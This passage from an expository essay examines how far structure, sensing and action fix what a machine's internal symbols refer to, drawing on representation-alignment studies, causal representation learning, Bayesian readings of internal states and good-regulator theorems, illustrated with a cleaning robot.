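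For Othello-GPT, this makes the later experiments with linear probes more persuasive than the first ones with non-linear probes, because a linear probe is much less able to compute the board state on its own.

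## How far structure alone narrows the interpretation

Suppose engineers have worked out which internal states a machine has and how those states relate to one another, and someone supplies a list of the objects that the machine's symbols might stand for and the relations among those objects that matter. Newman's objection then has no force, because it depends on letting any relation count. If the structure has n symmetries, exactly n ways of assigning the symbols to the objects fit it.

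Applying a symmetry to an assignment that fits gives an assignment that also fits, and any two assignments that fit differ by a symmetry. So if any assignment fits, the number that fit equals the number of symmetries, counting the one that leaves every room in place. The row of rooms in the cleaning robot's flat has two symmetries, which is why two of the six assignments fitted. The rule requires a complete record of which rooms share a door. If the robot had stored only D(g1, g2), four assignments would fit.

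### Points and lines

In his 2002 talk, Sloman used a richer example from geometry. Any two points lie on exactly one line, and any two lines meet at exactly one point. Swapping "point" and "line" turns each statement into the other, so anything that fits the statements still fits them when its points are read as lines and its lines as points. Sloman remarked that few systems have such a dramatic double reading.

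He did not count the readings, but we can for a small case. A *projective plane* is a geometry of this kind with at least three points on every line and at least three lines through every point. The smallest one has seven points and seven lines. If we call the points A to G, the lines are ABC, ADE, AFG, BDF, BEG, CDG and CEF. A line here is just a set of three points, and we cannot draw all seven as straight lines on paper.

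Suppose a machine has 14 names and a table of which pairs of names belong to a point and a line through it. The table does not record which names are for points. There are 14 objects, so there are more than 87 billion ways to assign the names. We can count the ones that fit by starting with those that give the point names to points:

1. The name for A can go to any of the seven points.
2. The name for B can go to any of the other six. C lies on the line through A and B, so its name must go to the third point on the new line.
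3. The name for D can go to any of the four points off that line.
4. No choices remain. E is the third point on the line through A and D, F is the third on the line through B and D, and G is the third on the line through C and D. Each line's name goes wherever its points go.

This gives 7 × 6 × 4 = 168 assignments. Another 168 give the point names to lines and the line names to points, so 336 fit in all. If we now tie some names to their objects, the number falls quickly:

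| What we know besides the list of objects | Assignments that fit |
|---|---|
| nothing | 87,178,291,200 |
| the table of points and lines | 336 |
| the table and the object of one point name | 24 |
| the table and the objects of two point names | 4 |
| the table and the objects of three point names, not all on one line | 1 |

The first tie excludes every swap of points and lines and removes the first of the three choices. How much a later tie adds depends on which name it ties. Once we have tied the names for A and B, tying the name for C adds nothing, because the table already determines what that name refers to, but tying the name for D fixes the rest of the interpretation.

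Sloman and Harnad disagree over whether structure or sensing contributes more to meaning, and each can cite these numbers. The table alone excludes all but 336 of the 87 billion possible assignments, which supports Sloman. But it does not narrow down what any single name stands for, because the plane is so regular that each name could still stand for any of the 14 objects. Harnad can point out that one tie leaves only six candidates for each of the other point names.

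### Regular and irregular structures

Joshua Engels and colleagues found in 2024 that some language models arrange their internal states for the days of the week in a circle. Suppose the seven days were equally spaced and we knew only their distances from one another. We could turn the circle by any number of days, or reflect it, without changing those distances, so 14 of the 5,040 ways to assign seven names to seven days would fit. If we tied "Monday" to its day, two would remain, the correct one and a mirror image in which the week runs backwards. Tying any second day as well would leave only the correct one.

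Suppose that Saturday and Sunday are closer together than any other neighbouring days. Rotating the circle then no longer preserves the distances, and the only reflection that does is the one that leaves Wednesday in place. Two assignments therefore fit before we tie any state to a day. If Friday is also slightly closer to Saturday than Monday is to Sunday, only the correct assignment fits.

Irregular structures like this are normal. Paul Erdős and Alfréd Rényi proved in 1963 that almost all large patterns of dots and lines have no symmetry except the one that leaves everything in place. Exact symmetries are therefore seldom the problem with real data, but two measured systems never match exactly. Researchers have to look for the closest match, and a wrong assignment may fit nearly as well as the right one, or even better.

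### Concepts in words and images

Quine's linguist could not tell from pointing whether "gavagai" applied to rabbits or to their parts. Roads and Love (2019), in *Learning as the Unsupervised Alignment of Conceptual Systems*, asked whether a learner could connect words with kinds of things without pointing. Foxes, rabbits and grass appear together in both photographs and conversation. Each concept might therefore have a distinctive place among the others, and the learner could look for the same place among the images and among the words.

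Roads and Love used word vectors from an algorithm that had processed 840 billion tokens of web text and placed words with similar neighbours close together. They applied the same algorithm to about nine million labelled photographs, which placed kinds of things close together if they appeared alongside similar things. The two systems had 434 concepts in common. A *mapping* pairs every word with one kind of thing. Roads and Love scored each mapping by how well the similarities between words agreed with the similarities between the kinds paired with them. The number of possible mappings has 958 digits, so they sampled up to 10,000 at each level of accuracy.

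Mappings with more correct pairs scored higher, with a correlation of .99 between accuracy and score. The correlation was weaker with fewer concepts, falling to .98 with 300, .96 with 100, .67 with 30 and .16 with ten. Larger mistakes also lowered the score more. Swapping two concepts from the same group, such as two fruits, lowered it by 0.16 percent on average, whereas swapping a fruit with a musical instrument or a bird lowered it by about eight times as much.

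However, the mapping with the highest score need not be the correct one. Roads and Love measured how often wrong mappings scored higher than the correct one, on a scale from 0 (always) to 1 (never). Two unrelated systems would be rated about .5. Words and images were rated .50 with ten concepts and .945 with 59. Adding a third system, based on which sounds occur together in recordings, raised these figures to .61 and .954. Choosing words that children learn early also helped when there were few concepts.

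Roads and Love showed that the information is there, but not that a learner could find the best mapping, because they did not search for it. People or machines had also sorted the contents of the photographs into kinds beforehand. In a further test, Roads and Love used a network that had learned from the pixels without such labels, and they report that it still aligned relatively well with the words.

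### Colours in people and language models

Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (2024), in *Gromov–Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences*, searched for the best match. They collected ratings of how different pairs of colours look, drawn from a set of 93, from 426 people with typical colour vision and 257 with red-green colour blindness. They then asked the language models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to rate the same pairs. This gave a table of differences for each group and each model.

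To match two tables without using the names of the colours, they looked for the weights Γ that make this sum as small as possible:

Σ (Dᵢⱼ − D′ₖₗ)² Γᵢₖ Γⱼₗ

Dᵢⱼ is the difference between colours i and j in one table, and D′ₖₗ is the difference between colours k and l in the other. Γᵢₖ is the weight with which the procedure matches i to k. The sum is small if colours that are far apart in one table are matched to colours about equally far apart in the other. The search can get stuck on a poor solution, so they ran it 500 times and kept the result with the smallest sum. They used the names only afterwards, to check how many colours had been matched to themselves.

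| Compared with people who have typical colour vision | Correlation if we know which colour is which | Colours matched correctly without names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | .77 | 85 of 93 |
| LAB, a standard formula for colour differences | .71 | 4 of 93 |
| GPT-3.5 | .62 | 11 of 93 |
| RGB, differences in amounts of red, green and blue | .60 | 5 of 93 |
| People with red-green colour blindness | .57 | 7 of 93 |

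Chance would give one correct match. The LAB formula had nearly as high a correlation as GPT-4 but matched hardly any colours. A high correlation can come from broad agreement, such as that reds are unlike greens, but matching individual colours requires agreement on much finer differences. In *Is my "red" your "red"?*, Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (2025) also matched people with typical colour vision to one another without using colour names, and again found that colour-blind people had a different structure.

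The result for GPT-4 does not show that the model worked out colours from structure alone, because its instructions identified each colour by a hex code, which gives the amounts of red, green and blue. The matching procedure ignored these codes, but the model needed them to produce its ratings. The failures of RGB and LAB make it unlikely that GPT-4 simply calculated distances from the codes. It may instead have learned from its training text how people describe and compare colours. The ratings are answers to questions, so they do not show whether the model's internal states for colours have the same structure.

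### Translation between text embeddings

A text embedding is a vector that a model computes from a passage so that passages with similar meanings get similar vectors. Two models give the same passage completely different numbers. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a translator between pairs of such models, without ever showing it two vectors for the same passage. It received a million vectors from each model, computed from different passages. Training pushed it towards four goals:

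- Translated vectors should be hard to tell apart from the other model's own vectors.
- A vector translated into the other model's space and back should return to where it started.
- A vector that passes through the translator's shared internal space and back to its own model should come out unchanged.
- The similarities among a batch of vectors should survive translation.

They tested the translator on new passages in batches of 8,192. A translation counted as correct if the right vector was closer to it than any other in the batch. For text models built on different underlying networks, between 82 and 100 percent of translations were correct. Untranslated vectors scored about 0 percent, as did standard matching algorithms, even though the algorithms had the full list of candidates. For models built on the same underlying network, untranslated vectors already matched almost perfectly, so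 those cases provide little evidence of what structure can do.

The method was less reliable outside these conditions. On medical records, accuracy ranged from 1 to 60 percent between unrelated models, and from 0 to 72 percent when one of the models was CLIP, whose training had included images. For one pair of models, accuracy was 92 percent with a million vectors from one side, 81 percent with 50,000 and 1 percent with 10,000. Training was also unstable. In a test with a fixed amount of training, only three of 15 runs for a pair of unrelated models reached 80 percent accuracy, compared with 14 of 15 for a related pair. Jha and colleagues therefore trained several translators for each pair and kept the best.

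The two models in each pair must already organise passages in similar ways for the translator to work as well as it does. It was trained without the correct pairs, so it could not have memorised them, and its accuracy on new passages would be very hard to reach by accident. Sutter and colleagues showed that a flexible enough map can find almost any algorithm in a network, but a follow-up, *mini-vec2vec* (2025), uses linear transformations for the same task, which leaves even less room for the map to supply the structure. Both models in each pair were trained on large amounts of human writing, though, so the result compares two records of the same language rather than language with the things it describes.

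### Whether representations converge

Jha and colleagues took their results as support for a strong form of the *Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. Minyoung Huh and colleagues had proposed this hypothesis in 2024, arguing that as networks become more capable, their internal representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, whether they learn from text, images or something else. If this were true, matches between words and pictures would become easier to find as models improved. Several papers in 2026 challenged the evidence.

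Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that two features of large models can make them look alike when they are not. Longer vectors score higher by chance on common measures of similarity. Models with more layers also have more pairs of layers to compare, and researchers usually report only the best pair. To correct for both, they repeatedly shuffled which image went with which caption and counted only similarity beyond what the shuffled data produced.

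They applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models. The correlation between a language model's ability and its similarity to vision models fell from .86 to .45 on a standard measure of global similarity, but stayed near .85 on a measure of whether items have the same near neighbours in both models. The distances to those neighbours did not match across models. Gröger and colleagues therefore proposed a weaker hypothesis, that networks converge on which items are near each other.

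Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) argued in *Back into Plato's Cave* that even this agreement is coarse. Huh and colleagues had checked, for 1,024 captioned images, how many of an image's ten nearest neighbours were also among its caption's ten nearest. With so few items, two models may agree only because nothing closer is available. When Koepke and colleagues enlarged the collection to 15 million, the share of common neighbours fell from 13.5 percent to 0.8 percent. For a picture of a car, a vision model might now pick another car in the same pose, while a language model picks a caption about the same make. Pairs of vision models, and pairs of language models, still shared between 35 and 62 percent of their neighbours in the enlarged collections.

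Agreement between images and text improved with longer captions, but only up to 100 to 250 words. It levelled off well below the agreement between two models of the same kind. Koepke and colleagues also found that, among newer language models, those that did better on reasoning benchmarks no longer came closer to vision models. They concluded that vision and language models share broad categories but arrange the details differently. This is compatible with the success of Roads and Love, who matched categories such as "fox" and "violin", and of Jha and colleagues, who mostly matched text models to each other. It gives little reason to expect that the same approach could match millions of individual pictures to their captions.

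Later papers examine more precisely what two models have in common. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) points out that measures of neighbours and measures of distance compare different things, so a contrast between them reflects more than the difference between small and large scales. According to *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026), the kinds of agreement that independently trained models reliably reach depend on how they are trained and what the training rewards.

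A record of neighbours contains less information than a record of distances, so more assignments can fit it. In the uneven circle of days, the distances excluded every assignment but one. If we knew only which days were next to each other, all 14 would fit again.

### What an output neuron stands for

Lässig (2025), in *Unambiguous Representations in Neural Networks*, proposed a way to measure how much a structure leaves open about its interpretation. The idea that conscious content must be unambiguous motivated the work, but the measure applies to any representation. Ambiguity is the conditional entropy H(I|R), the average uncertainty about the interpretation I that remains for someone who knows the representation R. It is zero if the structure fully determines the interpretation. If an output neuron is equally likely to stand for any of the ten digits, its ambiguity is log₂ 10, or about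 3.3 bits. A single name in the projective plane has an ambiguity of log₂ 14, or about 3.8 bits, both before and after we learn the table.

Lässig trained small networks to recognise handwritten digits. Each had ten output neurons, one per digit, and the experiment tested whether the connections alone reveal which is which:

1. For every pair of output neurons, compute how similar their incoming connections are. This gives a ten-by-ten table for each network.
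2. Average the tables of five networks whose neurons have known labels, to make a reference.
3. Take a new network and scramble the order of its output neurons.
4. Try all 3,628,800 possible orders and choose the one whose table is closest to the reference.

This method correctly identified 38 percent of the neurons in networks with ordinary training. With *dropout*, which switches off randomly chosen hidden units (here 20 percent) at each training step, it identified all of them in the ten networks tested. In untrained networks it identified 12 percent, close to the chance level of 10 percent. The two kinds of trained network recognised digits about equally well, so good performance does not guarantee an unambiguous structure. In the ordinary networks, many wrong orders fitted the reference almost as well as the correct one.

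The number of neurons mattered here too. When Lässig repeated the test on the dropout networks with only two of the output neurons, accuracy was exactly at chance, because swapping two neurons doesn't change the similarity between them. Accuracy rose relative to chance with each neuron added. The references also worked well for networks with different numbers and sizes of hidden layers.

In another experiment, a separate network learned to estimate each input pixel's distance from the centre of the image using the connections. Its estimates accounted for 84 percent of the variation in distance for ordinary networks and 70 percent for dropout networks, so dropout does not always make a structure less ambiguous. Turning or reflecting a square image leaves every pixel's distance from the centre unchanged, so the experiment did not test whether the connections distinguish left from right or top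 from bottom.

Lässig considered the objection that the matching procedure is itself an outside interpreter, like the program that reads a file as a picture. Lässig replied that the procedure discovers a pattern that recurs across networks rather than imposing an arbitrary convention. The procedure does discover the pattern, but the names of the digits came from the five labelled networks. Without those labels, it could show that neurons in two networks have the same role, but not that either neuron stands for seven.

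Lässig also acknowledged that the experiments measured H(I|R, C), where the context C includes the kind of system, the training data and what we are trying to identify. The structure might also supply some of this context. From the connections, a separate program could tell with 99.8 percent accuracy whether a dropout network had trained on digits or on pictures of clothing, but Lässig had given it those two options.

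Rich structure can therefore single out one match, or nearly so, within a chosen set of candidates. This does not answer Newman's objection, because the experimenters also chose the relations. Suppose we pair the word "fox" with pictures of rabbits and "rabbit" with pictures of foxes. We can define a new relation that holds between two kinds of picture to exactly the degree that the words paired with them are similar. The wrong mapping fits this relation perfectly, which is better than the correct mapping fits the relation that Roads and Love used. They had a good reason to prefer their relation, since it depends on which things people photograph together. But that reason concerns how the photographs came about, and we could not have learned it from the pattern of similarities.

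## How far sensing and acting narrow it further

Two quite different arrangements of causes can produce the same pattern of similarities or correlations, so a machine that only watches may never find out which one it is watching. Sloman expected feedback loops, which include acting as well as sensing, to limit what a machine's states could be about. An example with two lamps shows what acting contributes.

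### Watching and setting

Suppose the cleaning robot sees two lamps, X and Y, that may change once a minute. Each minute, X is on or off at random, with equal chance, and Y matches X nine times in ten. A random process might set X, with faulty wiring copying X to Y, or it might set Y, with the wiring copying Y to X.

| | X causes Y | Y causes X |
|---|---|---|
| both on | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| only X on | 0.05 | 0.05 |
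| only Y on | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| both off | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Y on while the robot holds X on | 0.9 | 0.5 |

The first four rows give the robot no reason to prefer either explanation, however long it watches. Picking out the minutes in which X happens to be on doesn't help, because Y is then on 90 percent of the time under both explanations. But if the robot holds X's switch in the "on" position, it overrides whatever normally sets X. Y is then on 90 percent of the time if X causes Y, because the wiring still copies X, but only half the time if Y causes X, because the switch doesn't affect Y. If Y comes on in nine out of ten such trials, the evidence favours X causing Y by about 40 to 1.

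One such intervention is enough to determine the causal direction between two observed variables that have no common cause, as von Kügelgen, Besserve and colleagues (2023) point out in *Nonparametric Identifiability of Causal Representations from Unknown Interventions*. If a hidden switch might control both lamps, the robot must also hold Y on and see whether X turns on.

If the robot has an internal state for "the lamp that controls the other one", watching the lamps leaves open which of the two the state stands for, but acting on them settles it.

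### Recovering hidden causes

A robot usually has to work out which lamps are on from thousands of camera pixel values, each of which depends on many things in the room at once. *Causal representation learning* is the attempt to recover the underlying variables, and how they affect one another, from such mixtures. A program usually learns an *encoder*, which turns an image into a few numbers, and a *decoder*, which turns those numbers back into the image.

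Accurate reconstruction does not show that the encoder's numbers are the right ones. Ahuja, Mahajan and colleagues (2022) note in *Interventional Causal Representation Learning* that if we scramble those numbers with any reversible function, a decoder that first unscrambles them can reconstruct the images just as well.

Aapo Hyvärinen and Petteri Pajunen proved in 1999 that if the mixing may be nonlinear, assuming that the hidden variables are statistically independent is not enough to identify them. Suppose the variables are how far a dart lands to the right of the centre of a board and how far above it, and that each follows the same bell curve independently of the other. Now rotate every landing point about the centre by an angle that depends on its distance from the centre. The rotated points have exactly the same distribution as the originals, and their two coordinates are again independent,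 but each new coordinate depends on both old ones. If we saw the darts only through an unknown distortion, we could not tell from any number of throws which pair of coordinates was the original.

The lamps have a similar alternative description. Instead of X and Y, we could use X and N, where N records whether the wiring made an error in that minute. X and N are independent, and together they determine whether each lamp is on. This description fits everything the robot sees, although it has no variable for the second lamp and no causal arrow.

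Interventions can exclude such alternatives. Ahuja and colleagues use pictures of two balls in which the position of the first ball influences that of the second. Suppose someone fixes the height of the second ball and takes many pictures while everything else varies. We require one of the encoder's outputs to stay constant across these pictures, without being told which variable was fixed or at what value. Their theorem has these conditions:

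- Over all the data, the true variables fill some region of their space instead of lying on a thin surface, and so do the learned ones.
- A polynomial of finite degree turns the variables into the image, its matrix of coefficients has full column rank, and the learned decoder is a polynomial of the same degree. The rank condition guarantees that different values give different images.
- While one variable is fixed, the others still fill a region of their own space.

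The first two conditions imply that each output is a weighted sum of the true variables plus a constant. If the output that stays constant gave any weight to the other three coordinates, it would change when they did, so it must depend only on the second ball's height. Its unit and zero point are still undetermined. If we fix a different variable in each of several datasets, we can recover each of them by the same argument, though not in any particular order. For smooth mixing functions that are not polynomials, Ahuja and colleagues prove only approximate recovery, which requires many fixed values for each variable.

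Von Kügelgen and colleagues drop the restriction to polynomials. They compare datasets from different *environments*, in each of which something has changed one hidden variable. They assume that:

- We know how many variables there are, and no variable indirectly causes itself.
- The same mixing function produces the images in every environment. It is smooth and reversible, and its inverse is smooth too.
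- Each intervention is *perfect*, meaning that it cuts the variable off from its usual causes, and leaves the other mechanisms alone.
- The variables are statistically independent only where the pattern of causes implies it.
- Their probability densities are smooth, and no combination of values is impossible.

With two variables, undisturbed data and one intervention on each variable are enough, even if we don't know which intervention affected which variable. The interventions must change the distributions everywhere, and the mechanisms must not match through a finely tuned coincidence. With more variables, the proof uses two different interventions on each one, and we must know which two datasets come from interventions on the same variable. The ratio between the two densities of the intervened variable must also rise everywhere or fall everywhere.

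The pairs of interventions let us cancel the effects of the camera and of all the untouched mechanisms, by dividing the probability density of the images under one intervention by their density under the other. The ratio depends only on the variable that both interventions changed, so a learned variable that accounts for it cannot be a mixture of that variable and others.

*Causal Representation Learning from General Environments under Nonparametric Mixing* (2026) proves that, when each change affects a single variable, knowing which datasets share a target is equivalent to knowing every target up to a renaming of the variables. According to the review in *Concept Modulation Models* (2026), if both the mixing and the causal relations are linear, one perfect intervention per variable is enough, and in the worst case necessary. *Beyond identifiability* (2026) allows each environment to change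 several variables at once. Under its assumptions, the number of environments needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of variables. This is plausible because ten environments give 1,024 combinations of "changed" and "unchanged", enough for each of 1,000 variables to have its own.

None of these methods recovers the variables' names or scales. Von Kügelgen and colleagues prove that interventions cannot do so in their setting, because for every intervention on the true variables there is an equally simple one on the renamed and rescaled variables that produces the same images. *Learning Linear Causal Representations from Interventions under General Nonlinear Mixing* (2023) explains that this is because nobody observes the hidden variables themselves. In the nonlinear setting, we could even stretch the scale for a ball's height so that equal steps on it no longer matched equal distances.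 The strength of each causal influence, measured by how much the distribution would change without it, stays the same under any such stretching.

A robot can use the record of its own commands to label a variable, for example as "the one that command 7 changes". This label ties the variable to a part of the robot, but the robot cannot learn from the label that the variable is the height of a ball.

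Two further limits matter more in practice. First, few of a robot's actions change only one thing. Pushing a door, for example, also moves the air, changes the light and makes a noise. Second, shifting a variable while its usual causes still affect it is generally not enough for full recovery. The theorems also compare only descriptions with a fixed number of variables and smooth mixing. They exclude Putnam's permuted readings, so they do not help settle his dispute with the causal theorists.

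### Reading internal states as beliefs

So far a researcher has recovered the causes from data. We can also start from the machine and ask which hidden causes its own states could be about. Virgo, Biehl and McGregor (2021), in *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners*, define what it takes to read a machine's states as beliefs. A reading has two parts:

1. a *model*, which lists the hidden states the world might be in, how they change and how probable each signal is in each of them
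2. a map that assigns each internal state of the machine a belief, in the form of probabilities for the hidden states

The reading is *consistent* if the beliefs change according to Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities. Whenever a signal takes the machine from one internal state to another, applying the rule to the old state's belief and the signal must give the new state's belief.

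Suppose the robot keeps a counter for each room. The counter starts at zero, goes up by one when the detector signals a tap, and goes down by one when it doesn't. We can read it as a degree of belief that the room has a tap. If the detector is right three times in four and the two possibilities start out equally likely, each signal multiplies or divides the odds by three. At a count of k, the probability of a tap is therefore 1/(1 + 3⁻ᵏ). But nothing in the counter tells us that the detector is right three times in four:

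| Counter | Belief in a tap if the detector is right 60% of the time | 75% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 60% | 75% | 90% |
| 2 | 69% | 90% | 98.8% |
| 3 | 77% | 96% | 99.9% |

Every column is a consistent reading, and so is every accuracy in between. It is also consistent to read the detector as usually *wrong*, so that a high count means there is no tap. The hidden states could also be about something other than rooms. In the version by Virgo, Biehl and McGregor, the same counter infers which of two biased coins someone is tossing.

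They also describe a machine that keeps separate totals for the two signals. We can read it as estimating a coin's bias, which could be anything from zero to one. If we look only at the difference between the totals, we can instead read it as choosing between the two coins. The world's hidden states differ between these readings, but the machine's behaviour fits both exactly.

Some readings fail. If any internal state could follow any other, whatever signal arrived, every consistent reading of a machine with finitely many states would give all the states the same belief. Its states can therefore carry different beliefs only if some transitions never happen. Beyond whether a transition can happen, its exact probability makes no difference. Every machine also has a trivial reading on which there is nothing to learn.

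Whether a reading is consistent depends only on what happens inside the machine. If a parrot that imitates running water fooled the detector, the robot's beliefs could still be consistent but false. To choose among the consistent readings, we have to look outside the machine, for instance at how accurate the detector is in the actual flat. Virgo, Biehl and McGregor suggest looking at the designer's intentions or at what evolution selected, which theories of function address.

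Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, add actions and goals. A POMDP is a decision problem in which the agent must act on partial evidence about the state of the world. A machine counts as solving one if its states can be consistently interpreted as beliefs and its actions are the best ones for achieving the goal given those beliefs.

This excludes readings on which the machine acts foolishly, but the observer can still attribute different beliefs to it by also attributing different goals. Suppose the robot fetches water from a room once the counter reaches 3 and not before, and that it only weighs the chance of finding a tap against the effort of the trip. If the detector is right 75 percent of the time, the robot behaves sensibly if a trip is worth making at 96 percent confidence but not at 90. If the detector is right 60 percent of the time, the same behaviour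 makes sense if a trip is worth making at 77 percent but not at 69. To rule out one of these readings, we need to know either how good the detector is or how confident the robot must be for a trip to be worth making. Biehl and Virgo also note that a machine with no outputs can have a consistent reading on which it influences the world, although its "actions" then exist only in the interpretation.

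### What success requires

If a machine reliably succeeds at a task, we have more evidence about what its internal states refer to. Roger Conant and Ross Ashby titled a 1970 paper "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system." On this view, a thermostat that keeps a room at the right temperature would have to be a model of the room.

Their proof establishes much less. According to *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025), the proof shows only that, under several strong assumptions, a regulator that makes its environment as predictable as possible must always respond to the same situation in the same way. A regulator that does the same thing in every situation could meet this condition, and it is hard to see what it would be a model of.

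Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, prove a version that covers every good regulator. An observer decides which combined states of machine and environment count as good. The machine is a good regulator if there is some set of these good states that the machine and environment never leave once they are in it. We can read each machine state as the belief that the environment is in one of the states paired with it in that set. These beliefs update consistently, and on this reading the machine always expects to stay within the good set.

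The reading may be trivial. The theorem covers a doorstop, which has one internal state, so its "belief" that the door is where it should be never changes. It also covers a detective, whose beliefs depend on the evidence in a complicated way. We can therefore infer very little from successful regulation alone about how much a machine represents. The observer also chooses what counts as the machine and what counts as success.

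Richens and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, reach a stronger conclusion by requiring much more of the agent, which must be able to pursue many different goals. They assume that the environment has finitely many states, that the agent can observe all of them, and that every state can be reached from every other. The agent has at least two actions, and the probability that an action leads from one state to another never changes. A goal can be a chain of sub-goals or a choice between such chains. The agent does not act randomly, and on every goal with up to n steps, its chance of success falls short of the best possible chance by no more than a fraction δ.

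Someone who can only give such an agent goals and watch its choices can work out how its environment behaves. Suppose the robot's hall door sometimes sticks, and we want to know how often it opens when pushed:

1. Give the robot an either-or goal. It may flash its light and then push the door 100 times with at most k successes, or sound its horn and then push the door 100 times with more than k successes.
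2. The robot cannot affect how often the door opens, so it does best to bet on the likelier outcome. Its first action reveals the bet.
3. Repeat this for different values of k. If the robot sounds its horn for values up to about 70 and flashes its light above that, the door opens about 70 percent of the time.

The theorem guarantees that, for a transition with true probability P, the estimate is wrong by at most

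√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

The possible error shrinks as the agent handles longer chains of sub-goals and fails less often, and it is largest for events that are as likely as not. For such an event and a perfect agent, goals of 51 steps limit the error to 0.1, but limiting it to 0.01 takes 5,001 steps. The estimate of a rare event's probability can remain almost unconstrained, because a small absolute error may be large compared with a tiny probability.

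An agent does not need to know the probabilities if its goals concern only the immediate result of its next action. Richens and colleagues prove that an agent can be perfect at all such goals while its choices carry no information about the probabilities. They also tested their method on agents in random environments with 20 states and five actions. These agents failed completely at some goals, so the guarantee did not apply, but the recovered probabilities were still accurate on average and became more accurate as the agents mastered longer goals.

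The result supports the idea that competence requires information about the world, but it does not show that the robot has a symbol for the door. The model is implicit in the agent's choices, and the agent may never consult anything like it when planning. The person asking the questions supplies the list of states and defines the goals in terms of those states. Reading a goal expression as "open the hall door" also depends on McDermott's condition that the robot's actions tend to match the interpretation.

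The robot also need not know which lamp controls the other if both change within the same minute and none of its actions affects one lamp alone. It can then plan perfectly using only the probabilities of the four combinations of lamp states. The difference starts to matter when something changes one lamp separately, as when a bulb burns out. Richens and Tom Everitt had shown in 2024 that an agent able to adapt to enough changes of this kind must have learned a causal model. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar one.

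### Two flats that no test can separate

The theorem assumes that the agent can see every state. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends it to agents that choose partly at random and see only part of the environment. The result holds even if every state gives the agent the same signal. This is possible because the goals refer to the hidden states, so an outsider who can see those states has to judge whether the agent succeeded. The agent can achieve a goal without knowing that it has. Cifuentes adds that if the goals refer only to what the agent observes, a perfect agent need not know the underlying world.

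Two flats show how much can then remain hidden. The small flat has one kitchen and one hall with two doors between them, so a robot that keeps going forward alternates between the two rooms. The large flat has two kitchens and two halls, alternating in a ring. Every kitchen has a running tap. The robot can go forward, go back or wait, and its only sensor is a microphone that detects running water.

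1. Put one robot in a kitchen of each flat, with the same program and memory. Both hear water.
2. Suppose that after some number of commands both robots are in the same kind of room. Going forward or back takes each of them to the other kind, and waiting leaves them where they are. After the next command they are again in the same kind of room and receive the same signal.
3. As the two programs have received the same signals, they choose the next command in the same way.

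No sequence of commands therefore produces different sensor readings in the two flats, so the robot cannot use these sensors and motors to find out which flat it is in. The two robots' internal states also stay identical to each other, apart from any random choices. If the robot stores K whenever it hears water, K goes with one room in the small flat and with two in the large one.

A better sensor would help if, say, one kitchen had blue tiles and the other had white. A new action can help too, even without a new sensor. Suppose the robot gains an arm and can turn off the tap in the room where it starts:

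| Commands, starting in a kitchen | Small flat | Large flat |
|---|---|---|
| forward | silence | silence |
| forward, forward | water | water |
| turn off the tap, then forward twice | silence | water |
| turn off the tap, then forward four times | silence | silence |

In the small flat, two moves bring the robot back to the tap it turned off, but in the large flat they bring it to the second kitchen, where the water is still running. By leaving a trace and checking for it later, the robot can tell whether the flat has one kitchen or two, even though the kitchens otherwise sound exactly alike.

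Still, we can build another rival. If one valve in the large flat controls both taps, turning off either tap silences both kitchens, and the two flats are again indistinguishable. More generally, we can build a rival to any environment by adding something that no signal depends on, such as a coin in a sealed box. The new environment has more hidden states but responds to every command as the old one did. Most such rivals are harmless, because the robot has no symbol for the coin. The two flats are a more serious case, because what K applies to differs between them.

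The robot's actual causal links still tie K to the flat it is in, but in the large flat they do not settle what K means. Both kitchens cause K equally often, so K could apply to kitchens in general, or the robot could be mistaking the two kitchens for a single room.

### Keeping hold of a referent

The recovery theorems assume that some things do not change. Von Kügelgen and colleagues assume the same mixing function in every environment, and Richens and colleagues assume fixed probabilities. In a real flat, dust settles on the lens, wheels wear down and people move the furniture. A symbol that once corresponded to the kitchen can stop doing so unless the robot checks and repairs the connection.

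Acting also helps the robot distinguish a change in its sensor from a change in the world. If a dark spot appears in the camera image, the robot can turn its head. The spot is on the lens if it moves with the camera, and on the wall if it stays in place there.

Suppose the robot arrives in what it takes to be the kitchen and hears no water. Someone may have turned off the tap, the microphone may have failed, or the robot may be in the wrong room. It can play a test sound to check the microphone and count the doors from its charging station to check its position. If both checks succeed, it should change what it has stored about the tap and keep using g1 for the same room. A robot whose only link to the kitchen was the sound of water could not draw that conclusion, because it could not distinguish the kitchen with the tap off from a different room.

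Several independent links therefore let a symbol keep its referent when one of them breaks. They also raise the question of which link the robot should trust when the links conflict permanently. The owners might, for example, move the sink, cooker and tiles to the bedroom and put the bed in the old kitchen. A robot that gives most weight to distance from the charging station will keep g1 for the old room and record that the room no longer has a tap. A robot that gives most weight to taps and tiles will transfer g1 to the new kitchen. Before the move, both robots may have stored the same sentences and driven the same routes. They differed in how they would correct themselves, which nobody would have seen in a flat that never changed.

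Even good checks detect only changes that affect some signal. If someone switches the robot off, carries it to an identical flat and switches it on again, every check succeeds. The robot then stores facts about the new kitchen under g1, alongside its facts about the old one.

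## What stays undetermined and what depends on it

The robot's symbol g1 became indeterminate when the robot moved to an identical flat, because it cannot tell the two kitchens apart. A symbol can also be indeterminate because several stages of one causal chain produce it, or because a concept covers different things that nobody has yet distinguished.

### Duplicate regions

In *Individuals* (1959), Strawson considered the possibility that a distant region of the universe repeats ours in every detail. A description of the robot's kitchen that included every scratch, and every fact about the surrounding town, would then fit the copy just as well. If we had only descriptions, nothing would determine which of the two kitchens our thoughts were about.

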